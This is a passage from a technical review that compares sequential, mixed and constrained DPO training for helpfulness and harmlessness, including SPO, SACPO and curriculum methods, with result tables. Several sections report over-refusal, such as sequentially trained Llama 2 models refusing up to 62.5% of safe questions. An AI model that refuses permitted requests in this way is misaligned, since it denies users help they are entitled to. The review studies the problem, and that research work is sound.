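Lou and colleagues compared the procedures on data where the objectives conflict. They started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on example instructions and then trained LoRA adapters with β at 0.1. The preference data was a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 pairs, to which they had added refusals. For sequential DPO, they trained on the helpfulness rankings and then on the harmlessness rankings, making two passes through the data for each.

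The paper that introduced Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), which adds a constraint to protect the first objective, used GPT-4 to compare SPO with sequential DPO and with mixed DPO. It didn't compare the two DPO methods directly. A lower win rate for SPO means the DPO method did better against it.

If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can use them to estimate the missing comparison between sequential and mixed DPO. The odds that sequential DPO beats mixed DPO equal SPO's odds of beating mixed DPO divided by its odds of beating sequential DPO. The values in the last column of the table were calculated this way for this report.

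| Model | Test prompts | SPO beats mixed | SPO beats sequential | Implied: sequential beats mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 87.3% | 81.5% | 61% |
| 7B | AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 77.9% | 78.0% | 50% |
| 7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 57.7% | 41.9% | 65% |
| 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 55.4% | 40.5% | 65% |
| 13B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 59.9% | 81.5% | 25% |
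| 13B | AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 59.0% | 81.5% | 25% |
| 13B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 58.6% | 57.5% | 51% |
| 13B | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 60.0% | 54.3% | 56% |

Sequential DPO looks better on harmlessness and at least as good on helpfulness for the 7B model, but much worse on helpfulness and about equal on harmlessness for the 13B model. The implied figures are rough because a judge model's preferences may not be consistent across three opponents, but the change in helpfulness is too large to dismiss for that reason.

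Lou and colleagues attribute the 13B result to overfitting, saying the larger model learned the harmlessness data so thoroughly that it gave extremely simple, harmless responses. Such responses can lose even on the harmlessness prompts, however safe they are, because GPT-4 also graded language quality and how well the response understood the user's intent. Without repeated runs, it isn't clear whether the reversal reflects model size or an unlucky run.

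Mixed DPO was a weak baseline because its merged labels were random when both responses were harmless. An ordinary mixture would have included every pair twice, once with each label, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two labels would have cancelled where they disagreed, but the helpfulness labels would still have provided a training signal when both responses were harmless. The training details also don't give the number of passes for mixed DPO, while sequential DPO made four in total. The results show that plain sequential DPO can fail badly when a second dataset rewards refusals, but they can't show whether pooling the same labels would have been better or worse.

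### Agents that use tools

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) compared the procedures on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an AI agent uses simulated tools, for example to update a patient's prescription. Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger is that the agent acts carelessly, such as by guessing a missing dosage instead of asking. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness.

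Plaut trained LoRA adapters on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the model from stage 1 as the reference model in stage 2. He repeated every run with three random seeds, each with a different split of the tasks into training and test halves. He used two judge models and always tested a trained model with the judge that had not labeled its training data. The table shows his published scores, averaged over the four models and both judges.

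| Training | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 | Safety, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety → helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Helpfulness → safety | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Combined score | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

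The scores in the last three rows are close. At the higher β, training on safety and then helpfulness beat the combined run on both measures by about 0.1 points. At the lower β, the sequential run was safer than the combined run but less helpful. Across all the training methods, safer models were generally less helpful, and the models lay roughly on one line (R² = 0.77). Plaut found no model that clearly improved on both measures, even though some of the models that supplied the training data, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both.

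If every procedure produces a point on the same line, a difference between two procedures may only mean that one put more weight on safety. A developer could then get the same result from the other procedure by changing the mixing ratio or the length of a stage.

Instead of mixing the two datasets for the combined run, Plaut averaged each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2 points. An average gap of 2 requires a total gap of 4, and neither score can differ by more than 3, so the chosen attempt must be at least 1 point better on both qualities. Plaut doesn't discuss this, but it means the combined dataset contains no pairs in which one attempt is safer and the other more helpful. This makes it more surprising that training on the dataset lowered helpfulness from 2.22 to about 1.7.

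Plaut acknowledges that insufficient data could explain the unimpressive result. The strict rule left 2,093 combined pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other, compared with 10,151 to 13,380 pairs in each single-objective dataset. He trained for three passes on the combined data instead of one, but the two-stage runs still processed about 2.4 to 3.4 times as many pairs in total.

The helpfulness training also looks weak. On its own, it left average helpfulness unchanged, and Plaut says he hasn't ruled out that it was ineffective in his setup. If so, the staged runs mostly measure the effect of safety training and provide little evidence about combining two objectives.

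### The same pairs in both procedures

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test with equal data. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, they checked whether training in stages gives a very different model from ordinary pooled training. This was a sanity check for their method of estimating how much each source of preference data contributes to a trained model. The method relies on the additive result for stages with a moving reference, which they prove for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

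One experiment split UltraFeedback into nine sources by prompt origin and trained a small model, SmolLM-135M-Instruct, using IPO with β = 0.1. Pooled training was a single run on the combined sources, with the original model as the reference. Sequential training used the same data one source at a time and updated the reference after each source.

For each held-out pair, they computed how strongly the model favoured the chosen response:

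$$G = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

They then took the average absolute difference in $G$ between the two procedures. Runs of the same procedure also differ when the random seed changes, so they measured that variation for comparison. The table gives the largest difference between pooled training and any of three sequential orders, and the largest between repeated runs of one procedure.

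| Number of sources | Between procedures | Between repeated runs | Pairs ranked differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 3.0% |

Switching between sequential and mixed training changed the model only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as changing the random seed did. With β at 0.1, IPO's target shift in $G$ is 5 on each training pair, so even the largest difference between the procedures is about a quarter of the target. The difference grew with the number of stages, both in absolute terms and relative to the variation between runs.

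This is good evidence that stages needn't matter much when the datasets are compatible. The labels in all nine sources are based on the same UltraFeedback scores, so the sources have different prompts but the same objective. For separate prompts, the ideal analysis predicts no difference between the procedures in a perfectly flexible model, and the experiment comes close to that even with a tiny model. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with helpfulness and safety data that conflict.

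The figures also do not show which procedure is better, because they measure disagreement on fixed responses, not accuracy or the quality of generated text. The share of pairs ranked differently may be low partly because preference training changes few rankings. If training on all nine sources changed only 5% of the original model's rankings, a 3% disagreement between the procedures would be substantial.

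### An experiment that would separate the causes

Unlike pooled training, two-stage training by objective separates the objectives and updates the reference halfway through. To tell the effects of these two changes apart, researchers could shuffle the pooled data, split it in half, and train on one half and then the other, updating the reference in between.

| Procedure | Data in each run | Reference |
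| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | All pairs | Original model |
| Random halves | A random half of the pairs, then the rest | Moves after the first half |
| By objective | All helpfulness pairs, then all safety pairs | Moves after the helpfulness pairs |

All three procedures would use every pair once and take the same number of steps. Any difference between the pooled run and the random halves would come from updating the reference and restarting the optimiser. Separating the objectives would explain any difference between the random halves and the run by objective, and developers need to know this effect when choosing between stages and a mixture. With more than two objectives, researchers could split a fixed data budget by source, as *STAGE* (2026) does for 15 stages of a constrained method.

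Because of the trade-off that Plaut observed, a comparison would need more than one run of each procedure. Researchers would need to vary the mixing ratio in the pooled runs and the number of pairs per objective in the staged runs, giving each procedure the same choices, and then compare the curves of safety against helpfulness at equal values of $D(\pi)$. They would also need several seeds, a separate test of over-refusal and scores based on generated text. If they also report reward margins, they should compute them against the original model throughout, as Bhandari and colleagues did.

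The comparison would take a manageable amount of compute. Plaut reports about 20 GPU-hours for each training run, including evaluation. At that rate, three procedures with five settings and three seeds each would take about 900 GPU-hours for one model, less than a tenth of what his full set of experiments used.

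## Whether the order of training matters

A developer who trains in stages must choose which objective comes first. Within one objective, the developer can also train on easy pairs before hard ones, an approach called curriculum learning. With ideal stages and a moving reference, the order of objectives makes no difference because their rewards add. In experiments, the effect of order has ranged from a fraction of a point to more than 40 points.

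### Safety training before or after other skills

The largest effect of training order comes from a study of SFT, not DPO. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on one task and then another, in both orders. Three of the tasks test capabilities such as common sense, and three test safety, including BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Forgetting is the model's accuracy on the earlier task before the second round of fine-tuning minus its accuracy afterwards. The table shows one pairing with BBQ.

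| Order | Final capability accuracy | Final BBQ accuracy | Forgetting of the earlier task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability → BBQ | 76.2% | 97.7% | 1.0 points |
| BBQ → capability | 77.6% | 54.6% | 43.5 points |

Putting the capability task last gained 1.4 points of capability and cost 43 points of safety.

The design of BBQ may explain part of this. Half of the standard questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Common-sense questions always have a definite answer. A model that had learned to always give one would fail that half of BBQ but could still pass the other half, for a score near 50%. If that happened here, the model lost the habit of saying that nobody can tell, rather than its safety training in general.

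Forgetting also differed between demographic groups, which the paper calls biased forgetting. It appeared for both BBQ and ToxiGenQA (a test based on toxic statements), whichever capability task followed. An average safety score can therefore hide larger losses for some groups.

This study differs from DPO on two preference datasets because it used SFT, which has no reference model to restrain drift, and its second task taught a skill instead of a preference. Under DPO, a later dataset can probably still erase safety training without containing anything unsafe, but the amount of safety lost is less likely to be the same. That amount should depend on the learning rate, since the harm from a small training step is proportional to the learning rate. The main experiments kept the batch size at 16, so they provide no evidence about the effect of batch size.

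### Rules of thumb for ordering objectives

The BBQ result suggests training the most important objective last, so that no later stage can erase it. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a method that restricts later updates to directions that matter little for earlier objectives. Harmlessness and helpfulness each scored higher when trained last than when trained first.

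The evidence for this rule is weaker with plain DPO. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, six of the eight objectives ended with higher accuracy when trained last. The two exceptions were both harmlessness objectives, and their gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The order never changed an objective's final accuracy by more than 3.8 points.

Final accuracy is a better guide than forgetting for choosing the training order. On PKU-SafeRLHF, final helpfulness accuracy differed by only 1.3 points between the two orders, so the forgetting of helpfulness is a weaker reason to train on it last than it appears. The model that trained on helpfulness last avoided this forgetting but also learned less about helpfulness.

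Another rule is to start with the objective that has the stronger training signal. Later training is less likely to erase it, and the final stage can then train only the weaker objective. On HelpSteer2, where verbosity has a much stronger signal than coherence, this order raised the final coherence score by 2.8 points but lowered the verbosity score by 3.8. On PKU-SafeRLHF, starting with the stronger objective, harmlessness, was slightly better for both objectives, though perhaps only because the helpfulness pairs also taught harmlessness.

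A third rule is to avoid ending on an objective that rewards refusals, because refusals can spread to harmless requests. The most dramatic example is Lou and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, which gave extremely simple responses after a final stage on harmlessness data with added refusals. They didn't train in the opposite order, so the same data might have caused similar damage in stage 1. Plaut tested both orders on agents that use tools. At the lower β, ending on helpfulness gave slightly better helpfulness and safety than the reverse order, but at the higher β it gave better helpfulness and slightly worse safety.

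The evidence from DPO leans slightly towards ending on helpfulness, but a three-stage baseline from Lin and colleagues suggests that this order is risky when safety is the priority. They trained Llama 3 with DPO on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, using UltraFeedback for the last two. The share of harmless responses ended at 52.7%, only 6 points above its level before training, while helpfulness gained 21 points and truthfulness 14. Harmlessness reached 87.3% with their own method, so the later stages had probably erased much of what plain DPO learned in stage 1. A developer who ends on helpfulness should test safety again after the final stage.

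The order of examples within a single DPO run seems to matter less, although the evidence is ambiguous. Zbib and colleagues compared data files labeled as having harmless prompts first, harmful prompts first, or the two interleaved. In the four models with direct results for all three files, over-refusal varied by at most 0.5 points and refusals of harmful prompts by at most 0.9. But training software often shuffles data by default, and if it did so here, the models saw the pairs in random order regardless of the file's label.

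### Easy pairs before hard ones

Curriculum learning requires a way to rank pairs by difficulty. Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses prompts with four responses that GPT-4 or human raters have ranked from best to worst. It pairs the best response with the worst for the easy pair, with the third-best for the medium pair, and with the second-best for the hard pair. Training has three stages, from easy to hard, and each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference model.

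This ranking compares pairs only within a prompt. As Kumar, Smith and Yadav point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an "easy" pair from one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair from another. Their method, Staged-Competence, puts all pairs on one scale. Before training, the model writes its own response $\hat y$ to each prompt. A small text encoder then turns this response and the two responses in the pair into vectors $e$, and the pair's score is

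$$s = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_w)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_l)\big)$$

A high score means the model's response is already similar to the chosen one, so the pair is easy. Kumar and colleagues sort the pairs by this score, split them into three equal groups and train on the easiest group first, updating the reference model after each stage. Each stage begins by sampling only the easiest pairs in its group. The fraction of the group available for sampling grows roughly as $\sqrt{t/T}$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps in the stage, so about half of the group is available a quarter of the way through.

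The training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of every response and kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In 82% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, even the chosen response was unsafe, and in 87% of the HH-RLHF pairs, even the rejected response was safe.

They started from versions of three open models without safety guardrails and trained LoRA adapters with three random seeds. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged here over the three benchmarks of harmful prompts. "Growing pool" means sampling from a set that starts with easy pairs and adds harder ones.

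| Method | Order of pairs | Reference | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Moving | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
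| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool within each | Moving | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence lowered harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO. The success rate across five kinds of jailbreak attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, or 16.5 points. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead gives reductions of 16% and 20%. These are probably percentage points from earlier runs, because the relative reductions in the full paper are 58% and 44%.

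The improvement had only small visible side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and over-refusal stayed below 2%. The benefit varied greatly between models. In single-seed runs on three sizes of Qwen3, harmful responses fell by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 29 points at 8 billion.

### How much of the gain comes from the order?

The comparison between standard DPO and the sequential baseline comes closest to isolating order, because both use one stage and a fixed reference. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard lowered harmful responses by 4.2 points on average. This is evidence that sorted data can work better than shuffled data, but none of the five methods trained from hard to easy. STAGE, covered below with replay, uses that order.

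The growing pool changes more than the order, because it also makes the model see easy pairs more often. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes available when $t/T$ reaches $d^2$, and its chance of selection then shrinks as the pool grows. Relative to uniform sampling, its expected number of appearances is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d)$$

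The easiest pairs appear about twice as often as under uniform sampling, while the hardest tenth makes up only 1% of the examples instead of 10%. In Staged-Competence, this applies within each of the three groups. Some of the gain may come from rarely training on the hardest pairs, and a developer could get that part of the gain by filtering the data.

Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They had an SFT version of Llama 2 7B write two responses to each HH-RLHF prompt, scored both with a reward model, and called a pair easy if the scores differed by more than a threshold. DPO on the 20,000 easy pairs gave an average reward of 1.91, slightly more than the 1.86 from DPO on all 80,000 pairs. They argue that two similar responses give DPO opposing gradients, and that annotators are more likely to mislabel such pairs. *Small-Margin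 Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) instead keeps the hard pairs in the data but trains on them with a supervised loss.

The benefit may also come from updating the reference model, which lets the trained model drift further from its starting point. By the end of training, Staged-Competence favoured the chosen responses by about 2.5 times as much as standard DPO did. Kumar and colleagues didn't include a control with three random groups and the same reference updates, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the extra drift.

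Gou and Nguyen tested a reversed curriculum. Their full method trains with DPO on the easy pairs and then uses the hard prompts for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the DPO model as the reference. This method scored a reward of 2.80, compared with 2.51 for PPO alone and 2.32 for the reverse order. Reversing the stages also meant ending on DPO instead of PPO, which could lower the score by itself because PPO directly optimises the reward model used for this evaluation. The choice of reference had a larger effect than the order. When PPO came last but used the SFT model as its reference, the reward fell to 1.92.

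### Which claims have support from both orders

| Claim | Evidence | Orders tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later capability training can erase safety | *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* | Both, with SFT |
| An objective does best when trained last | Bhandari and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Both, with small differences under plain DPO |
| Safety first and helpfulness last works at least as well as the reverse | Bhandari and colleagues; Plaut | Both, with small and partly mixed differences |
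| Ending on refusals ruins helpfulness | Lou and colleagues | Helpfulness first only |
| Easy pairs should come before hard ones in DPO | Kumar and colleagues | Easy first and random, but not hard first |
| DPO on easy pairs should come before PPO on hard prompts | Gou and Nguyen | Both, but the algorithms change places too |

For DPO, claims about the order of objectives have been tested more fairly than claims about difficulty, but they concern much smaller effects. Running Staged-Competence from hard to easy would fill the main gap with little compute. Kumar and colleagues used 450 to 600 GPU-hours for 45 main runs, so testing the reversed order on all three models with three seeds would take roughly 90 to 120 GPU-hours.

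## Adding a constraint that protects earlier objectives

Whatever the order of training, the loss in a plain DPO stage has no term for earlier objectives. Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), which Lou and colleagues released in May 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, adds one. Computing it requires the models from earlier stages but not their data.

### How SPO works

Stage 1 is ordinary DPO and turns the original model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. For each later stage $n$, Lou and colleagues start from a constrained problem:

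$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}[R_n] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{n-1}) \le H_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_i] \ge H_i \ \text{ for every } i<n$$

Training aims to maximize the new reward while keeping the model's drift from the previous model, $D_{\text{KL}}$, at or below $H_0$ and its average reward on each earlier objective $i$ at or above a threshold $H_i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same average log-ratio as $D(\pi)$ above, but relative to the previous model.

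The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace each limit with a weighted term in the objective. With two stages, β is the weight on drift and α is the weight on the earlier reward, and the solution is

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp\!\big((\alpha R_1 + R_2)/\beta\big)$$

The rest follows the derivation of DPO. Solving for $R_2$ leaves a term in $R_1$, but stage 1 has already expressed $R_1$ as $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ plus a part that depends only on the prompt. Putting both into the Bradley–Terry model gives the stage 2 loss:

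$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1)\big]$$

$$\phi_1 = \log\frac{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \phi_2 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses under the stage 2 labels. $\beta\phi_2$ is the ordinary reward margin of stage 2, and $\beta\phi_1$ is the stage 1 margin on the same pair. The stage 1 margin stays fixed throughout stage 2. It is positive if stage 1 moved the model towards $y_w$ and negative if stage 1 moved it towards $y_l$.

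Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2)$. A positive $\phi_1$ raises this weight and a negative one lowers it, so the model learns more from pairs on which the two objectives agree. At the start of stage 2, $\phi_2$ is zero, so plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.1, SPO gives a weight of 0.57 to a pair with a stage 1 margin of 3, and 0.43 to a pair with a margin of −3. With α at 0.7, the weights are 0.89 and 0.11.

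But the weight is never negative, so if a pair has only one label, as most do, every SPO step on it still favours the response the new label prefers, even if stage 1 strongly preferred the other. SPO slows learning from conflicting pairs but never uses them to teach the earlier preference.

### More than two stages

With the same α for all earlier objectives, the reward in stage $n$, apart from terms that depend only on the prompt, is

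$$R_n = \beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_n}{\pi_{n-1}} - \alpha\sum_{j<n}(1-\alpha)^{\,n-1-j}\,\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{j-1}}\Big]$$

Here $j$ runs over the earlier stages, starting from 1. The loss is again $-\log \sigma$ of the difference in $R_n$ between the chosen and rejected responses. With α at 0.1, the coefficients in stage 4 are 0.1 for the change made in stage 3, 0.09 for stage 2 and 0.081 for stage 1.

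It looks as if the oldest objective gets the least protection, but in the ideal case it gets the most. Stage 2 has already added an extra share of $R_1$, and the shrinking coefficients stop stage 3 from counting that share twice. Multiplying out three ideal stages gives

$$\pi_3 \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\big(((1+2\alpha)R_1 + (1+\alpha)R_2 + R_3)/\beta\big)$$

Each new stage adds α to the weight of every earlier reward. After 15 stages with α = 0.1, the first reward would have 2.4 times the weight of the last.

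The extra terms require little computation. Earlier models no longer change, so a developer can store the log-probabilities they gave to each response and reuse them. Lou and colleagues say that SPO therefore needs no additional inference, which is true when every stage uses the same prompts and responses, as theirs did. If a new dataset contains new pairs, the developer has to run every earlier model on them once.

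### What the constraint adds in theory

Plain sequential DPO with a moving reference already keeps the first reward in full. Substituting the stage 1 solution into SPO's gives

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\big(((1+\alpha)R_1 + R_2)/\beta\big)$$

SPO therefore raises the weight of the first reward from 1 to $1+\alpha$. In the comply-or-refuse example, where the two datasets favour complying with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the final probability of complying from 0.86 to 0.88. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.18, the final model complies more often than the stage 1 model did, even though the stage 2 labels favour refusing.

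In the ideal case, SPO gives exactly the model that plain DPO would give with the stage 1 β divided by $1+\alpha$, so the same result doesn't require a new loss. With Lou and colleagues' settings, this means lowering β from 0.1 to 0.091.

If SPO helps much more than this in practice, it must be correcting a way that real training departs from the ideal. Some researchers rely on the moving reference alone. *$\phi$-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, uses the previous model as the reference and treats this as a safeguard against forgetting. Its preferred responses also agree with what the model learned earlier, so its data helps too. On HH-RLHF, where the data did not help in this way, Bhandari and colleagues found forgetting despite a moving reference.

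### SPO against plain sequential DPO

Lou and colleagues tested SPO mainly in the Llama 2 experiments described earlier, in which models were trained last on harmlessness data with added refusals. Setting α to zero turns SPO into plain sequential DPO, so the two methods differ only in α. With α at 0.1, their 7-billion-parameter SPO model was almost as helpful as a model trained only on helpfulness (winning about 48% of comparisons) and almost as harmless as one trained only on harmlessness (46% to 48%).

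The clearest difference was in over-refusal. The 7B models were trained for two passes through the helpfulness data and five through the harmlessness data, and were tested on 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval after each harmlessness pass.

| Passes through the harmlessness data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe questions refused, plain sequential DPO | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
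| Safe questions refused, SPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lou and colleagues call this overfitting, but too many passes can't be the main cause, because the refusals peaked after a single pass and then fell by half. More likely, the model quickly learned the refusals they had added to the data.

They also varied α and scored the 7B models' responses with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better on both, but the two scales aren't comparable.

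| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness reward | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness reward | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from raising α from 0 to 0.05. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 adds only 0.31 to helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by 2.60.

That first step is hard to explain. An α of 0.05 should barely matter in the ideal case, and it changes the gradients only moderately. If stage 1 left a refusal with a margin of −14, which is as large as any average that Bhandari and colleagues measured after stage 1, the pair's starting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The model may be near a tipping point, where a modest push determines whether it starts refusing everywhere. Alternatively, the run with α at zero may have been unlucky. Lou and colleagues give only one figure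 for each value of α, so repeating the runs at 0, 0.01 and 0.05 would be an easy way to find out.

### Tests with four objectives

Lou and colleagues built an artificial test in which the objectives did not conflict. They took 10,000 examples and defined four objectives, each rewarding responses that contain a different special token. In each stage, they added that stage's token to every chosen response, while the other three tokens appeared in both chosen and rejected responses with a probability of 10%. A perfect model would include all four tokens in every response.

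| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

This result is the best evidence that SPO does more than reweight the objectives. The later labels were neutral about the earlier tokens, so ideal sequential DPO would have kept all the tokens, but in practice it lost nearly all of them except the last.

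The test also suggests how SPO protects token 1. Its extra term can do so only through pairs in which only one response has the token, since otherwise $\phi_1$ is close to zero. If Lou and colleagues added the tokens to each response independently, 18% of the later pairs were like this. In half of those, the chosen response had token 1 and SPO gave the pair more weight; in the other half, the rejected response had it and SPO gave the pair less. The effects of the two halves would cancel under plain DPO, but SPO's weighting produces a steady push towards token 1. SPO could not protect the token if the later dataset lacked this accidental variation.

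The gap was much smaller on HelpSteer2, which has real labels. Lou and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. SPO beat plain sequential DPO in 57.3%, 55.3% and 57.6% of comparisons on the first three and lost narrowly on verbosity, with 49.4%. Helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same objective in this dataset, so the model had less to forget under plain sequential DPO.

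### How far to trust these results

The largest effects come from data that Lou and colleagues altered to make the objectives conflict. They also trained a 7B model on the original PKU-SafeRLHF data, this time with harmlessness first. SPO beat plain sequential DPO in about 76% of comparisons on harmlessness and 53% to 56% on helpfulness, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the added refusals. But win rates don't measure how unsafe the losing responses were, so it's unclear how much safety the plain model had lost.

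Developers also have to set α by hand. The original problem has thresholds $H_i$, and the right α is the value that just satisfies them. If α is fixed at 0.1, the earlier reward can fall below its threshold. Lou and colleagues describe a way to adjust α during training to keep the earlier reward near a threshold, but their main results use the fixed value.

A more basic problem is that $\phi_1$ may not measure the earlier objective well. Its sign is right on a pair exactly when the stage 1 margin is positive for the response that the earlier labels prefer. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, this was true for 66% of new helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, so the sign was wrong about a third of the time even on prompts like those in training. It may be wrong more often on harmful prompts, which the helpfulness data rarely covers. Lou and colleagues avoided this problem because their stages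 used the same pairs with different labels, but a developer who gets a safety dataset with its own prompts a year later would face it.

The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, as does Alpaca, the instruction data that Lou and colleagues used to prepare it. A newer chat model has had far more alignment training before DPO, so a few thousand refusals may affect it differently.

### Changing β instead of the loss

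A month before SPO appeared, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar mathematics. They wanted the model with the highest helpfulness reward $R_1$ whose average safety reward $R_2$ stays above a threshold. The solution is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_1 \exp(\lambda R_2/\beta)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model after ideal helpfulness training and λ is the weight needed to meet the safety threshold. This is the result of a plain DPO stage with $\pi_1$ as the reference and β/λ in place of β. They call the method SACPO. It has no extra term in the loss, and in theory the stages can come in either order.

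In the comply-or-refuse example, doubling β in stage 2 (so that λ is 0.5) gives a final compliance probability of 0.88, the same as SPO with α at 0.1. Raising β in the later stage is thus the simplest way to protect the earlier stage's objective.

Wachi and colleagues tested this by training a 7B Alpaca model on the unaltered PKU-SafeRLHF data. Safety training after helpfulness training made the model much more harmless and only slightly less helpful, and changing β/λ smoothly shifted the balance between the two. The model also beat one trained with Safe RLHF, a more complicated reinforcement-learning method, on both measures. Reversing the order usually gave similar results, but they differed markedly at a β/λ of 0.01, the weakest restraint. GPT-4 judged responses to only 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 safety prompts, too few for small differences to be reliable.

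Given these results, plain sequential DPO seems to have collapsed in Lou and colleagues' experiments because of the added refusals and the fixed β. Lou and colleagues compared several values of α with a single plain run at β = 0.1, but they didn't test plain sequential DPO with a higher β in stage 2. If that also prevented the refusals, SPO's extra term would be unnecessary for two objectives, though the token test suggests it might still help with four.

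SACPO also has a tuning problem, because nobody knows the right λ in advance. Wachi and colleagues' bound on the loss of performance grows exponentially with the error in λ. They considered updating λ during training but judged it slow and unstable, since any estimate of a language model's safety is noisy. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) do update it in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. Their method first trains a model for reward with ordinary DPO, then uses that model as the source of reward information while training a second one under a cost limit, much as SPO uses $\phi_1$. They report a good trade-off between reward and cost on 7B and 8B models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *BSO* (2026) objects that SACPO still needs several training stages, but that's no drawback for a developer who already has the stage 1 model.

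### Later tests of SPO, and limits on the weights

Lin and colleagues ran the most useful retest of SPO, using it as a baseline for their own method, OrthAlign, in the three-stage experiment described earlier (harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness). Each cell in the table lists results for plain DPO, SPO and OrthAlign, in that order.

| Model | Data for stages 2 and 3 | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
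| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | UltraFeedback | 52.7 / 58.4 / 87.3 | 70.9 / 71.1 / 71.6 | 67.0 / 64.2 / 66.6 |
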